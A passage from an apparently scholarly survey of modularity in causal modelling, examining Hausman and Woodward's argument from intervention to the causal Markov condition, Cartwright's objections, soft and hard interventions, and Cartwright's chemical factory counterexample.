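The requirement on equations does not directly cover systems in which causes only make their effects more or less likely. For these systems, Hausman and Woodward require that if X and Y are distinct variables and X does not cause Y, an intervention that sets X leaves the probability distribution of Y unchanged. In Pearl's notation, P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

The example of Cheryl's bananas meets this requirement. She has migraines on 26% of days whether her doctor makes her eat a banana every day or bans bananas. If the ban had raised the figure to 40%, either bananas would affect migraines after all or the system would not be modular.

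Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, identifies two features of this version that limit what follows from it. One is that it considers variables in pairs. Suppose a switch controls two fair coins. When it is off, the coins land independently, and when it is on, they always land the same way up. Each coin lands heads half the time whether the switch is on or off, so the requirement is met even if the modeller doesn't list the switch as a cause of either coin. But the switch does affect how often the coins match.

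The other feature is that the interventions are "arrow-breaking", or hard: they cut X off from its usual causes. The requirement therefore describes a disturbed system, but the causal Markov condition also has to hold in the undisturbed system, where X still depends on those causes. An argument from modularity to the Markov condition has to infer what holds in the undisturbed system from what holds in the disturbed one, and Steel argues that Hausman and Woodward's argument does not succeed.

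In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their 1999 argument and set out to reconstruct it. They changed the argument from modularity to the Markov condition more than the idea of modularity itself, and Steel finds both features he criticises in the 1999 and 2004 formulations. Hausman and Woodward also disputed Cartwright's claim that the Markov condition usually fails when a probabilistic cause produces a by-product along with its main effect.

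A companion paper from December of that year, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), adds two expectations about causes. The first is that if two variables are correlated, some causal connection explains the correlation. The second is that whether variables are independent under intervention bears on whether they are independent without it. Hausman and Woodward argue that a system that violated the Markov condition would also violate these expectations. Both go beyond the claim that setting X does not change its non-effects, and the second directly addresses the gap between disturbed and undisturbed systems.

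### The parts of a mechanism

In 2002 Woodward used modularity to answer a different question, namely what makes something a part of a mechanism. He argued that it must be possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave, even if nobody can do so in practice.

Woodward includes this requirement in a necessary condition for an acceptable model of a mechanism. The model must describe an organised set of parts. It must describe each part's behaviour with a generalisation that is invariant under some interventions, and each generalisation must be changeable independently of the others. The model must also let us work out how the mechanism's overall output would vary if someone changed a part or its inputs.

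His main example is a block sliding down an inclined plane. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with a force of mg sin φ, where m is the block's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of the slope. Friction acts in the opposite direction. It equals μN, where N is the normal force that presses the block and the plane together, and μ is a number that depends on the two surfaces. Since N is mg cos φ, the net force down the slope is

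mg sin φ − μmg cos φ.

Woodward describes two changes to this system. Someone could grease the plane, which lowers μ, or move the whole apparatus to a place with weaker gravity. For a block of 1 kilogram on a slope of 30 degrees, with μ at 0.3, the forces in newtons might be as follows:

| Situation | Pull along the slope | Normal force | Friction | Net force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.9 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
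| Greased plane (μ = 0.1) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Weaker gravity (g = 1.6) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Greasing the plane changes the rule for friction but not the rule for the pull of gravity. Weaker gravity reduces both the pull and the friction, because the block presses less hard on the plane. But friction is still 0.3 times the normal force, so its rule has not changed. Modularity allows a change in one part to alter the values of variables elsewhere, as long as the rules for the other parts stay the same. Modularity also lets an engineer add a part. If a rope over a pulley connects the block to a second weight, the rope exerts a new force on the block, but the rules for the other two forces still hold.

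This version covers a different kind of change from the 1999 requirement, which concerns interventions that set variables to particular values. Greasing the plane changes how friction depends on the normal force rather than setting friction to a value, so it is a soft intervention unless the modeller treats μ as a further variable.

Scientists can test such a model, as an example from biology shows. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes when lactose is present. According to François Jacob and Jacques Monod's model, one gene produces a repressor, a protein that normally blocks the genes for the enzymes, and lactose leads to the production of a substance that disables the repressor. If the parts can be changed independently, replacing the repressor gene with a defective one should leave the enzyme genes working as before but permanently switched on. Cells with the defective gene make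 the enzymes at full levels, with or without lactose. If lactose acted directly on the enzyme genes, a defective repressor gene should not have this effect.

Woodward infers from the condition that if any change to the rule for one supposed part automatically changes the rule for another, the division into parts is probably wrong. The tax changed both solved equations for the supply-and-demand market, and so would any other change in how the producers set prices, because the demand equation still ties quantity to price. By the same reasoning, a change in only the households would also change both solved equations, so they do not describe separate parts of the market.

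The diagnostic is harder to apply when nobody knows a system's true parts. One change that disturbs two rules does not show that a division into parts is wrong, because an imprecise change can affect two separate parts at once. An investigator would need reason to think that every way of changing one rule changes the other, and no set of experiments can test every way. Under Woodward's condition, as in Pearl's reply to Lucas, a failure of independence counts against the proposed parts and never against the claim that mechanisms have independent parts.

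The condition still excludes a good deal. Woodward thinks models in mechanics and molecular biology often satisfy it. But psychologists often explain behaviour with box-and-arrow diagrams, and he finds they seldom give convincing evidence that anyone could change what happens in one box separately from the others. He takes this as a reason to doubt that such diagrams describe real mechanisms.

### Does modularity follow from what causal claims mean?

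According to Cartwright, Hausman and Woodward think our concept of a causal law implies modularity, meaning that the separate effects in a system can be manipulated independently. If they are right, anyone who writes down a system of causal equations is committed to modularity.

The argument for this requirement starts from what interventionists take an equation to mean. On their reading, Z = X + 3Y + V implies that if an intervention raised Y by 1 and X stayed the same, Z would rise by 3. In the undisturbed system, Y depends on X through the equation Y = 2X + U, and an intervention that sets Y overrides that equation. If overriding it also changed the equation for Z, then Z might rise by some other amount or not at all, and the coefficient 3 would be wrong about the very intervention it is supposed to describe. So the equation for Z can be correct only if it still holds when an intervention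 overrides the equation for Y.

Someone could reply that the coefficient 3 describes only changes in Y that leave both equations in place. A change in one of the other causes of Y, which U stands for, would raise Y in this way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that interventionists usually read "if an intervention set Y to 4, Z would be 13" as a claim about all such interventions in the circumstances that the model covers. On that reading, the 3 must also be right for interventions that cut Y off from X.

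This argument supports the claim that if an intervention sets Y, the equation for Z still holds. It does not establish that an intervention on Y is possible. Suppose that nothing could change X or Y without changing the other. On the usual philosophical treatment of counterfactuals, any claim that begins with an impossible "if" is true. It would then be true that Z would be 1 if someone set Y to 0 while X was 1, and also true that Z would be 7. Interventionists reject that treatment for this reason, but they still have to decide what an equation means when the interventions it covers are impossible.

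The entry describes two ways to respond. A theorist can let the do-operator set any variable in a model to any value, without asking whether anything in the world could bring this about. Or the theorist can hold that X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible in some meaningful sense. In the sense the entry prefers, an intervention is possible if a well-supported theory describes it coherently and determines what would follow, even if it is physically impossible. For example, nobody can move the Moon, but physicists can predict what the tides would do if it were further away. This sense covers many causes that people cannot manipulate, but it does not guarantee that every variable in every causal system can be set separately from the others.

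Hausman appears to accept the stronger commitment. In a 1998 passage that Cartwright quotes, he writes that the belief that causes make their effects happen "presupposes the possibility of intervention". Cartwright replies that this may be true of how people acquired the concept of causation without being true of every case of causation. People could have learned what causes are by pushing and pulling things, and then discovered causes that nothing could change separately. If that is right, the meaning of causal claims requires that equations survive whatever interventions are possible, but not that every variable have an intervention of its own.

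## Requirements on equations and requirements on variables

Philosophers have used the word "modularity" for three requirements. One is that equations continue to hold under intervention, another is that each variable can change separately, and the third concerns probability distributions. The table compares them.

| Requirement | What must be true | What it permits | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
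| Equation-level modularity | Someone can replace the equation for any variable while every other equation still holds | Predicting the result of an intervention by replacing one equation and reusing the rest | Enrolling everyone in a training programme also changes the equation for employment |
| Variable-level modularity | Setting a variable by an intervention leaves the distribution of every variable it does not cause unchanged | Concluding that X causes Y because setting X changed how often Y occurs | Banning bananas changes how often Cheryl has migraines, though bananas do not cause them |
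| Independent settability | Interventions can set the variables to any combination of their values | Testing one variable's effect while holding the others at any chosen values | Nothing can change one variable without changing another |

Pearl states the requirement on equations, and so do Hausman and Woodward for deterministic systems. Their probabilistic version is the requirement on distributions. Evans and Shrapnel, in *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation*, describe modularity as the requirement that an intervention on X does not alter how Y depends on its causes that lie off the path from X to Y. In the grill model, the flame lies on the path from the gas level to the meat, so their wording would allow an intervention on the gas level to change how the meat responds to the flame, which the requirement on equations forbids.

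Cartwright states independent settability most exactly, but she does so to deny that every causal system has it. She attributes this requirement, or something close to it, to Pearl, Hausman, Woodward, LeRoy and several other economists, though she admits their views differ. The attribution is true of Pearl only as a claim about his mathematics, not about what anyone could bring about.

### How an equation can fail unnoticed

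Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and shows the result on a screen. Let Z be 1 if the coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails, and let Y be 1 if the screen shows heads and −1 if it shows tails. The machine has a switch, X. Y = Z when X is at its normal setting of 0, but setting X to 1 reverses the display, so that Y = −Z. A modeller who doesn't know what the switch does writes Y = Z and draws no arrow from X to Y.

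This model passes the variable-level test for every pair of variables. The coin lands heads half the time in either switch position, so the screen shows heads half the time whether or not the display is reversed. Forcing the screen to show heads affects neither the coin nor the switch, and turning the coin over doesn't move the switch. But when the switch is at 1, the modeller's equation is wrong on every toss. So a model can pass a pairwise test of variable-level modularity without being modular at the level of equations.

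The model passes only because the coin is fair. If the coin landed heads 70% of the time, setting the switch to 1 would reduce the share of heads on the screen from 70% to 30%. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives a similar example in which the causes determine only the probability of the effect. Two causes, S and W, each take the value 0 or 1. The effect R occurs 20% of the time when S and W are equal and 80% of the time when they differ. If W is 1 exactly half the time, R occurs half the time whatever value an experimenter gives S. If W were 1 on 60% of occasions, changing S from 0 to 1 would lower the frequency of R from 56% to 44%.

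An experimenter can reveal the switch's effect by holding the coin fixed. With the coin heads up, moving the switch from 0 to 1 changes the screen from heads to tails. Under Woodward's 2003 definition, which Eberhardt examines, X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or its probability, while interventions hold all the other variables in the set at some values. The switch is therefore a direct cause of what the screen shows. Variable-level modularity concerns only variables that X does not cause, so it does not apply to the switch and the screen.

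Adding the missing arrow and writing Y = (1 − 2X)Z gives a model that meets both requirements, so the machine is not a counterexample to modularity. The example shows only that setting one variable at a time and looking at each of the others separately can fail to reveal that a model is wrong.

Holding the coin fixed also requires knowing that it exists. If nobody can observe W, no hard intervention on S or R will reveal that S affects R. Under Woodward's definition, S is then not a direct cause of R relative to S and R alone, but it is one relative to S, R and W. Eberhardt does not think this makes the definition inconsistent. A defender can reply that there is no practical reason to list a cause that makes no difference in any experiment on the observed variables.

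### From equations to variables and back

In an acyclic model, equation-level modularity does imply variable-level modularity, given one further assumption. Suppose that X does not affect Y, directly or indirectly.

1. X is then not among the causes of Y, or the causes of those causes, however far back we go.
2. Because the graph is acyclic, we can solve the equations in order, starting with the variables that have no parents. This gives Y as a function of error terms and outside variables, and the calculation never uses the equation for X.
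3. An intervention on X replaces the equation for X. By equation-level modularity, every equation in the calculation still holds, so Y is the same function as before.
4. If the intervention also leaves the joint distribution of the error terms and outside variables alone, Y has the same distribution as before.

The pair Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V is an example. If X, U and V are independent and each has a variance of 1, Y has a variance of 5. Setting Z to 0 leaves that variance at 5, because Z does not affect Y.

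The assumption in step 4 does not follow from the fact that the equations still hold. Suppose news of compulsory training led many motivated people to leave town. Each person's motivation and chance of finding work would still depend on the same causes in the same way. But the population would contain fewer motivated people, so the distribution of motivation would change even though enrolment does not cause motivation.

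The error terms need not be independent, as long as the intervention leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The same argument applies to all the variables that X does not affect, taken together, so it would also rule out Steel's switch, which changes how often two coins match without changing how often either lands heads.

The argument can fail when a model contains loops. Suppose a model contains A = B and B = A, with no error terms. Any shared value satisfies both equations, so they don't determine the value of A and B. Something that happened during an intervention on X could change both from 1 to 2, and both equations would still hold, even if no arrow led from X to A or B.

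Getting back from variables to equations takes a stronger requirement on variables. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, work with probabilities instead of equations. Their counterpart of equation-level modularity is that the probability of each variable given its parents stays the same under any intervention on other variables. For acyclic graphs that satisfy the Markov condition before and after every intervention, they prove this equivalent to three conditions taken together:

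- If no arrow leads from X to Y, changing X while interventions hold every other variable fixed does not change the distribution of Y.
- If changing X and changing Z each has no such direct effect on Y, changing both together has none either.
- Setting the parents of Y to certain values gives Y the same distribution as observing them at those values.

The coin machine model that has no arrow from the switch to the screen fails both the first of these conditions and the original one. Given that the coin lands heads, the probability that the screen shows heads is 1 when nobody touches the switch and 0 when someone sets the switch to 1.

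Bareinboim and colleagues prefer the condition on pairs because it requires simpler experiments. If a variable in a ten-variable model has two parents, an investigator could intervene on 127 different groups of the other seven variables. The whole model has only 90 ordered pairs of variables. But testing a pair means holding the other eight variables fixed, which can be done in 256 ways if each has two values, so the advantage is smaller than these numbers suggest.

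The equivalence also holds only for probabilities. Suppose nobody can observe the coin, so the modeller includes it in the error term and writes Y = U. Setting the switch to 1 changes this equation to Y = −U, but no intervention on X or Y reveals the change, because the screen still shows heads half the time unless someone forces it. The two equations differ only in what they imply about individual tosses. If the screen showed heads on a particular toss with the switch at 0, it would have shown tails with the switch at 1. Pearl's structural equations imply counterfactuals of this kind, so equation-level modularity is stronger than any requirement on the distributions of the observed variables.

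### What hard and soft interventions can test

A hard intervention on a variable shows how its value affects other variables. Someone who holds the grill's flame at 1, 2 and 3 in turn learns how well the meat cooks at each value, and that changing the flame doesn't change the gas level. But these experiments don't show how the flame depends on the gas, because each one overrides the equation that relates the flame to the gas.

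Partly blocking the burner is a soft intervention because the flame is lower at each gas level but still rises with the gas. If the mechanisms are autonomous, the equation for the meat should hold for all the flames the altered grill produces. Soft interventions therefore test more directly whether one equation still holds when another changes. Editing the weights of a neural network is this kind of change.

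Eberhardt constructs a case in which a soft intervention reveals a cause that hard interventions do not. An investigator observes three binary variables, X, Y and Z. X affects Y, and Y affects Z. A hidden variable U affects X and Z, and another, V, affects Y and Z. The investigator wants to know whether X also affects Z directly.

Suppose it does. When U, X and Y are all 1, Z is 1 in 65% of cases if V is 1 and in 90% if V is 0. V is 1 in 40% of cases, so the average is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 90% = 80%. Eberhardt's rival model, which has no arrow from X to Z, also gives 80%. Observing Y doesn't help to tell the models apart, because when X is 1, Y is 1 in 80% of cases whatever the value of V. The two models give the same probabilities for the undisturbed data and for every hard intervention on X, Y and Z, alone or in combination.

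Suppose that when both V and X are 1, a soft intervention raises the chance that Y is 1 from 80% to 85%. Observing that Y is 1 then becomes slight evidence that V is 1, which changes the average. If nothing else changes, Z is 1 in about 79.8% of the cases where X and Y are both 1, while the model without the arrow still predicts 80%. Detecting this difference would take a very large sample, and no sample would reveal it with hard interventions alone.

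This weakens the practical defence of Woodward's definition. X is not a direct cause of Z relative to the three observed variables under that definition, because it allows only hard interventions and requires that intervening on X change Z. But an experimenter can discover that X affects Z by making the right soft change to Y, without observing U or V.

Eberhardt also stresses that soft interventions can be difficult to carry out. An experimenter can usually perform a hard intervention without knowing what normally causes the variable. Adding $5,000 to everyone's income is a soft intervention that needs no such knowledge either, but changing the chance of Y for one particular combination of values of a hidden and an observed variable is "easier described than implemented". The choice of soft intervention also matters, because changing the chance of Y only when V is 1 and X is 0 would not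 have distinguished the two models.

### Changing a law and changing a value

Cartwright distinguishes two ways in which each effect in a system might be able to take any value, whatever values the other effects take. In the first, a different system is possible with the same laws, except that a new law fixes the value of that effect, which is close to equation-level modularity. In the second, the laws stay the same and each effect has its own cause that can bring it to any value, which ensures independent settability.

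Cartwright's *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality* makes both ideas precise for deterministic systems with linear equations. She finds the idea of replacing laws in Pearl's work, and among several ideas in Hausman and Woodward's. To test the results of setting Y to 0, she adds the law Y = 0 and drops every law that has Y as its effect, along with every law derivable by substituting the causes of Y for Y.

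The last step lets Cartwright count Z = 7X + W as a causal law and still predict correctly what happens when someone sets Y. Setting Y to 0 removes this derived law and keeps the original one, Z = X + 3Y + V. So equation-level modularity can hold for a list of equations that give each variable's direct causes, even though it would fail if the list also included every law derived from them.

For the version with separate causes, Cartwright requires each effect to have a cause that adds to the influence of the others. In Y = 2X + U, this cause is U. Y can be 10 when X is 3, if U is 4, or when X is 1, if U is 8. She also requires that these special causes be able to take any combination of values while the laws stay the same. They may still be correlated or share a cause, although her earlier paper on modularity also required them to be statistically independent.

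When a system meets these conditions, an investigator may not have to interfere with it. The right combinations of values will occur in the long run, so the investigator can wait for cases in which one cause varies while the others stay the same. Cartwright prefers the word "variation" to "intervention" for this reason.

Neither kind of modularity implies the other. Suppose a car's throttle and the slope of the road both affect how fast an axle turns, and the axle drives a pump. Changes in the slope might produce any axle speed at any throttle setting, while the pump responds to the axle as usual. But a brake that held the axle at one speed regardless of the throttle might heat the pump until it failed. In that case, each effect can vary under the existing laws, but replacing the law that governs the axle's speed breaks the law that governs the pump.

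Conversely, suppose that Y = 2X and Z = 3Y, with no error terms. As long as these laws hold, Y cannot vary unless X does, so Y has no cause independent of X. But someone might disconnect Y from X, set Y by hand and find that Z = 3Y still holds.

Independent settability also doesn't guarantee that a model's equations are correct. An experimenter could set the coin, the switch and the screen to any of their eight combinations of values, but the equation Y = Z would still fail when the switch was at 1.

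### Variables tied by definition

Sometimes variables cannot be intervened on separately because of how they are defined. Suppose, as a simplification, that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. A patient with an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 50 then has a total of 180. No drug could raise that total to 200 without changing at least one of the two levels.

Woodward calls the requirement on variables independent fixability. A set of variables meets it if interventions could set each variable to any value it can take individually, whatever values the others are set to. These combinations need only be allowed by logic, mathematics, definitions and part-whole relations. Cartwright's condition is more demanding because it concerns what nature allows while the system's laws hold. A toaster's rack and lever, bolted together, pass Woodward's test because no definition connects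 them, but they fail Cartwright's. LDL, HDL and their total fail both.

This failure is not evidence against causation, because LDL does not produce total cholesterol by any mechanism. The equation Total = LDL + HDL is arithmetic rather than structural, and it has no autonomy. A modeller who treated it as structural would represent an intervention that sets the total to 200 by replacing the equation with Total = 200 and leaving LDL at 130 and HDL at 50. The new model would then have a total of 200 with parts that add up to 180, which is impossible.

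Dropping LDL and HDL and keeping only the total creates another problem, because there are many ways to set the total to a given level, and they have different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's percentage risk of heart disease is 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL. The patient above has a risk of 18%. Raising LDL by 20 brings the total to 200 and the risk to 20%. Raising HDL by 20 also brings the total to 200 but lowers the risk to 16%. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, also uses cholesterol to make this point. It adds that the total could still be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total.

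Independent fixability therefore helps to reject a set of variables, but it doesn't pick out a single best one. LDL and HDL together pass the test, and so do total cholesterol and the proportion of it that is LDL, as long as the total is above zero. With the second pair, raising the total has a definite effect on the risk because the modeller has specified that the proportion stays the same. Evans and Shrapnel similarly hold that a modeller has to choose a level of detail at which interventions are possible and the relations between the variables are sufficiently modular.

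Other non-causal relations can mislead modellers in the same way. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of the relation between the concept of a bicycle and the property of having wheels. They suggest that this may explain why machine learning researchers disagree about whether an object's category causes the observed data or the data cause the category. If the relation between category and data is not causal, both views are wrong.

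Woodward also uses independent fixability to answer some philosophers' argument that a mental state cannot cause anything because the underlying brain state already causes all of its supposed effects. Testing the mental state's own contribution would require changing it while holding the brain state fixed. If the brain state completely determines the mental state, this is impossible in the same sense as changing total cholesterol while holding LDL and HDL fixed. Woodward concludes that the demand for such a test is misplaced, and that its impossibility doesn't show that mental states have no effects.

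### Independent mechanisms and clusters

Modularity is easy to confuse with two other ideas. One is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which machine learning researchers use to infer causes from data. In the sense relevant here, it holds that knowing one mechanism gives us no information about another. For example, knowing how often Cheryl has a potassium deficiency should not help us predict how often a deficiency gives her a migraine.

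The principle can help identify the direction of causation, because a description that runs from effect to cause usually lacks this independence. Cheryl has a migraine on 26% of days and is deficient on 69% of those days. If she were deficient on 40% of days instead of 20%, and nothing else about her changed, she would have a migraine on 42% of days and be deficient on 86% of those. So among people who differed from Cheryl only in how often they were deficient, the frequency of migraines would predict the share of migraine days that were also deficient days.

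Researchers often state this principle together with modularity, but mechanisms can be independent in one sense and not in the other. If two heaters come from the same faulty batch, finding that one gives off too little heat is a reason to expect the same of the other, but repairing one doesn't change the other. The grill is the opposite case. A cook can't learn how heat acts on meat from knowing how gas produces a flame, but soot from burning kerosene could still change how the meat cooks.

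The other idea is clustering. Network scientists call a network modular if its nodes fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. A common measure, Q, is the share of connections that lie inside groups minus the share expected if connections were random but each node kept the same number of them. For two triangles joined by one connection, six of the seven connections lie inside a triangle and the expected share is one half, so Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36.

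Q depends only on which nodes are connected, so it can be high or low regardless of what happens under an intervention. A model in which every earlier variable affects every later one has no clusters, but replacing one of its equations may leave the others unchanged. Two tightly connected groups of components in a machine may have almost no connections between them but share a power supply, so that changing one group alters how the other behaves.

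## Does modularity imply the causal Markov condition?

Some writers use "modularity" as another name for the causal Markov condition. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), which estimates the effects of energy efficiency measures, does so when it introduces causal graphs. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) lists the two separately, and they do seem different. The Markov condition describes the correlations in an undisturbed system, while modularity describes what stays the same when the system is disturbed. But if Hausman and Woodward are right, modularity implies the Markov condition. Modularity would then give scientists a reason to trust the condition, which many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume.

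### What independent error terms prove

Pearl and Verma's 1991 theorem gives one route to the Markov condition. Take an acyclic system in which each variable X is a function of its parents and an error term, U_X. (A variable that gets its value from outside has no parents, so its error term alone determines it.) Suppose that the error terms are mutually independent, so that knowing any of them tells us nothing about the rest. Let **Y** be any group of variables that X does not affect.

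1. U_X appears only in the equation for X, so it can influence only X and whatever X affects. Solving the equations in order therefore gives the parents of X, and all the variables in **Y**, as functions of the other error terms.
2. Since the error terms are mutually independent, U_X is independent of the parents of X and **Y** taken together.
3. Now consider only the cases in which the parents of X have some particular values. Among these cases, learning **Y** still tells us nothing about U_X.
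4. With its parents fixed, X varies only with U_X. So learning **Y** tells us nothing about X either, which is what the Markov condition requires.

The proof does not use modularity. It assumes that the error terms are independent, and it needs the equations to be true only of the undisturbed system.

Equation-level modularity does not guarantee that the error terms are independent. If a modeller leaves potassium out of Cheryl's case, two equations remain, one setting bananas equal to an error term and the other setting migraines equal to another. These equations are modular, because a doctor who bans bananas replaces the first and leaves the second unchanged. But both error terms include potassium, so they are not independent, and the Markov condition fails.

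The obvious response is that the model should have included potassium. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes states the Markov condition only for sets of variables that have no hidden common causes. *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen*, an essay that identifies the condition with uncorrelated error terms, similarly advises modellers who find two correlated error terms to draw an arrow between the corresponding variables or add a new variable that causes both. This advice works only if every such correlation has a causal source that modellers could add to the model.

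### From control to independence

Hausman and Woodward try to derive the Markov condition from the idea that people can use causes to control their effects. Suppose that X does not cause Y. They need to show that X and Y are independent once the parents of X are fixed. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. X depends on its parents and an error term. Among cases where the parents have the same values, X varies only because the error term does.
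2. Correlations do not arise without a causal explanation. If the model omits no common cause, the error term of X is therefore uncorrelated with the other causes of Y.
3. Any influence of the error term on Y then has to go through X, so a change in the error term works like an intervention on X.
4. By variable-level modularity, interventions on X leave the distribution of Y unchanged, because X does not cause Y.
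5. So among cases where the parents of X have the same values, X and Y are independent.

Cheryl's case makes the third step easier to accept. She eats a banana on 90% of the days when she is deficient in potassium. On the other deficient days, the shop may have run out. If the shop's stock has no other connection with her migraines, an empty shelf affects her much as a doctor's ban would. If migraines were rarer on those days, she could prevent some migraines by keeping bananas out of the house, and bananas would be a cause of migraines. Since bananas are not a cause, migraines should be equally common on deficient days with and without a banana, and they are.

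When the parents of X determine it completely, X is constant once they are fixed, and a constant is independent of everything. The argument is therefore needed only where something besides the parents makes a difference to X.

When Hausman and Woodward rebuilt the argument in 2004, they left aside most of their wider dispute with Cartwright about causation and manipulation. In their companion paper, they added two expectations that support the steps modularity cannot. The expectation that correlations have causal explanations supports step 2, and the expected connection between disturbed and undisturbed systems supports step 3.

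Stating these expectations also limits the conclusion, because a critic who gives up one of them can keep modularity and still reject the Markov condition.

### Testing causes and using them

Cartwright approves of Hausman and Woodward's project because she thinks an account of what causation is should explain why our methods for finding causes work, and they are trying to provide that explanation. But she denies that the link they describe exists.

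One of her objections concerns what their main premise says. Hausman and Woodward present the Markov condition as the "flip side" of the fact that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Put as a conditional, that fact is:

- If X causes Y, some intervention on X changes Y.

The proof uses a different claim:

- If some intervention on X changes Y, then X causes Y.

The second is the converse of variable-level modularity: a relation is causal if it passes a particular test. Cartwright points out that this leaves open whether causes are useful for control.

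One of the two claims can be false while the other holds. Suppose a fertiliser raises a crop's yield by three tonnes but also attracts pests that destroy exactly three tonnes. The fertiliser affects the yield by two routes, but no intervention on it changes the yield. This makes the claim about control false for this pair of variables, but it does not contradict the claim about testing.

Cartwright is right about which claim the proof uses. But the objection counts less against Woodward than against the slogan, because he explains causation by what happens under interventions and so also accepts the claim about testing. Interventionists can still use the premise, as long as they don't describe it as the claim that causes are means of control.

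Cartwright also argues that the proof is invalid, and that scientists can have the kind of test it relies on even when the Markov condition fails. If she is right about both, there should be a system that violates the Markov condition but in which interventions correctly show, for every pair of variables, whether one causes the other.

### The chemical factory

Cartwright (1999), in *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition*, describes such a system. A factory runs a chemical process that makes its product 80% of the time. The process also makes a pollutant whenever it makes the product, and only then. The two substances go into separate tanks. Neither causes the other, and the process is their only common cause.

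If the process screened off the product from the pollutant, the probability of getting both in a given run would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In fact it is 0.8. Over 1,000 runs the difference is large:

| Result of a run | Number of runs if the Markov condition holds | Number of runs in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Product and pollutant | 640 | 800 |
| Product only | 160 | 0 |
| Pollutant only | 160 | 0 |
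| Neither | 40 | 200 |

The same thing happens at other success rates. If the process succeeds with probability q, both substances appear with probability q, whereas the Markov condition requires q². These are equal only when q is 0 or 1. A cause that completely determines its effects therefore screens them off from each other, and the problem arises only when the cause is probabilistic.

Suppose a worker now pours some of the product into its tank before every run. The pollutant still appears in 80% of runs, and the same would be true if the worker drained the product tank instead. Gebharter and Retzlaff (2018), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, make the same point about filling the tank by hand. So the contents of the two tanks satisfy variable-level modularity, and an experimenter could discover that neither substance causes the other, even though the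 Markov condition fails.

Hausman and Woodward's argument fails here because the leftover variation in the product does not work like an intervention. When the process is running, the chance event that determines whether the product appears also determines whether the pollutant appears, whereas the worker's bucket has no such connection with the pollutant.

Whether the premise against unexplained correlations excludes the factory depends on what counts as an explanation. Cartwright can say that the correlation has a causal explanation, since one process makes both substances. The premise is then true of the factory, and the argument is invalid. Hausman and Woodward could reply that a common cause explains a correlation only if it screens off its effects from each other. The premise then excludes the factory, but it also assumes much of what they set out to prove.

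### Is the cause described too coarsely?

Defenders of the Markov condition usually reply that Cartwright's description is incomplete. Perhaps the exact temperature and mixture in the reactor determine whether a run succeeds. If so, "the process is running" groups together conditions that lead to success and conditions that lead to failure, and a more precise variable would screen off the two substances from each other. The problem would be the same as recording Cheryl's potassium only as high or low when the exact level matters.

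Hausman and Woodward suggested in 1999 that the model lacks an intermediate event, the firing of the reaction. In their version, running the plant makes the reaction fire 80% of the time, and the reaction always makes both substances when it fires. Given the firing, the probability of each substance is 1, and so is the probability of both, so the firing screens them off from each other. Cartwright answered that her example includes no such event. She could also say that the firing itself produces its effects only by chance, in which case the same problem arises between the firing and the two substances.

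A third possibility is a hidden common cause alongside the process. Schurz (2017), in *Interactive Causes*, defends common causes that fail to screen off their effects. Gebharter and Retzlaff report his argument that a hidden cause can't explain the correlation, because the two substances are uncorrelated when the plant is off. A further common cause would normally keep them correlated even then, unless its influence happened to cancel out. This argument seems too quick, because the purity of the raw materials might affect both substances only when the plant is running. The correlation would then disappear when the plant stops, without any coincidence.

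In a real factory, one of these replies would probably be correct. Clark Glymour, who helped develop methods that rely on the Markov condition, objected that Cartwright's factory does not exist. That is a fair reason for a chemist to keep assuming the condition. It is a weaker defence of Hausman and Woodward's proof, because a proof is valid only if there is no case, even a fictional one, in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

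### Adding a non-causal link

Schurz accepts Cartwright's description and changes the theory instead, as do Gebharter and Retzlaff. Schurz argues that the Markov condition contains three independent principles, one of which is that common causes screen off their effects. He argues that the decay of unstable particles is the main counterexample to this principle, and he calls a cause that violates it an interactive common cause. His revised condition requires such a cause to screen off its effects only when it is inactive.

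Gebharter and Retzlaff object that this leaves the remaining correlation unexplained. They hold that dependence always comes from some structure, so if fixing the common cause does not remove a correlation, the effects must have some further connection. In the factory, they say, the connection is chemical, because the process splits a compound that can yield the product only by also yielding the pollutant. They call such a rule a distribution condition because it governs how parts or quantities are divided once the common cause occurs.

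To represent the connection, they add a dashed double-headed arrow between the product and the pollutant. Mathematically, the arrow behaves like a hidden common cause, which correlates two variables although neither causes the other, so intervening on one does not affect the other. The amended graph therefore allows the two substances to be correlated while the process is running, and it correctly predicts that filling one tank by hand does not affect the other. This graph satisfies a general form of the Markov condition that covers both kinds of arrow.

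Gebharter and Retzlaff also give a less fanciful example than the factory. A rich uncle leaves four million dollars to his nephew and six million to his niece, but a random process such as a coin toss decides whether anyone carries out his will. After his death, seeing that the niece has about six million makes it much more likely that the nephew has about four. But this example supports the reply that the cause is too coarse, because the result of the coin toss is a common cause of both inheritances, and a model that included it would need no special arrow.

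A drawback of the dashed arrow is that one could be added for any correlation that a common cause fails to screen off. Gebharter and Retzlaff admit that they have no general method for telling such a link from a hidden common cause. They also save a broader principle than the one Hausman and Woodward wanted to prove. If only causal arrows count, the factory still violates the Markov condition.

### Cases from quantum mechanics

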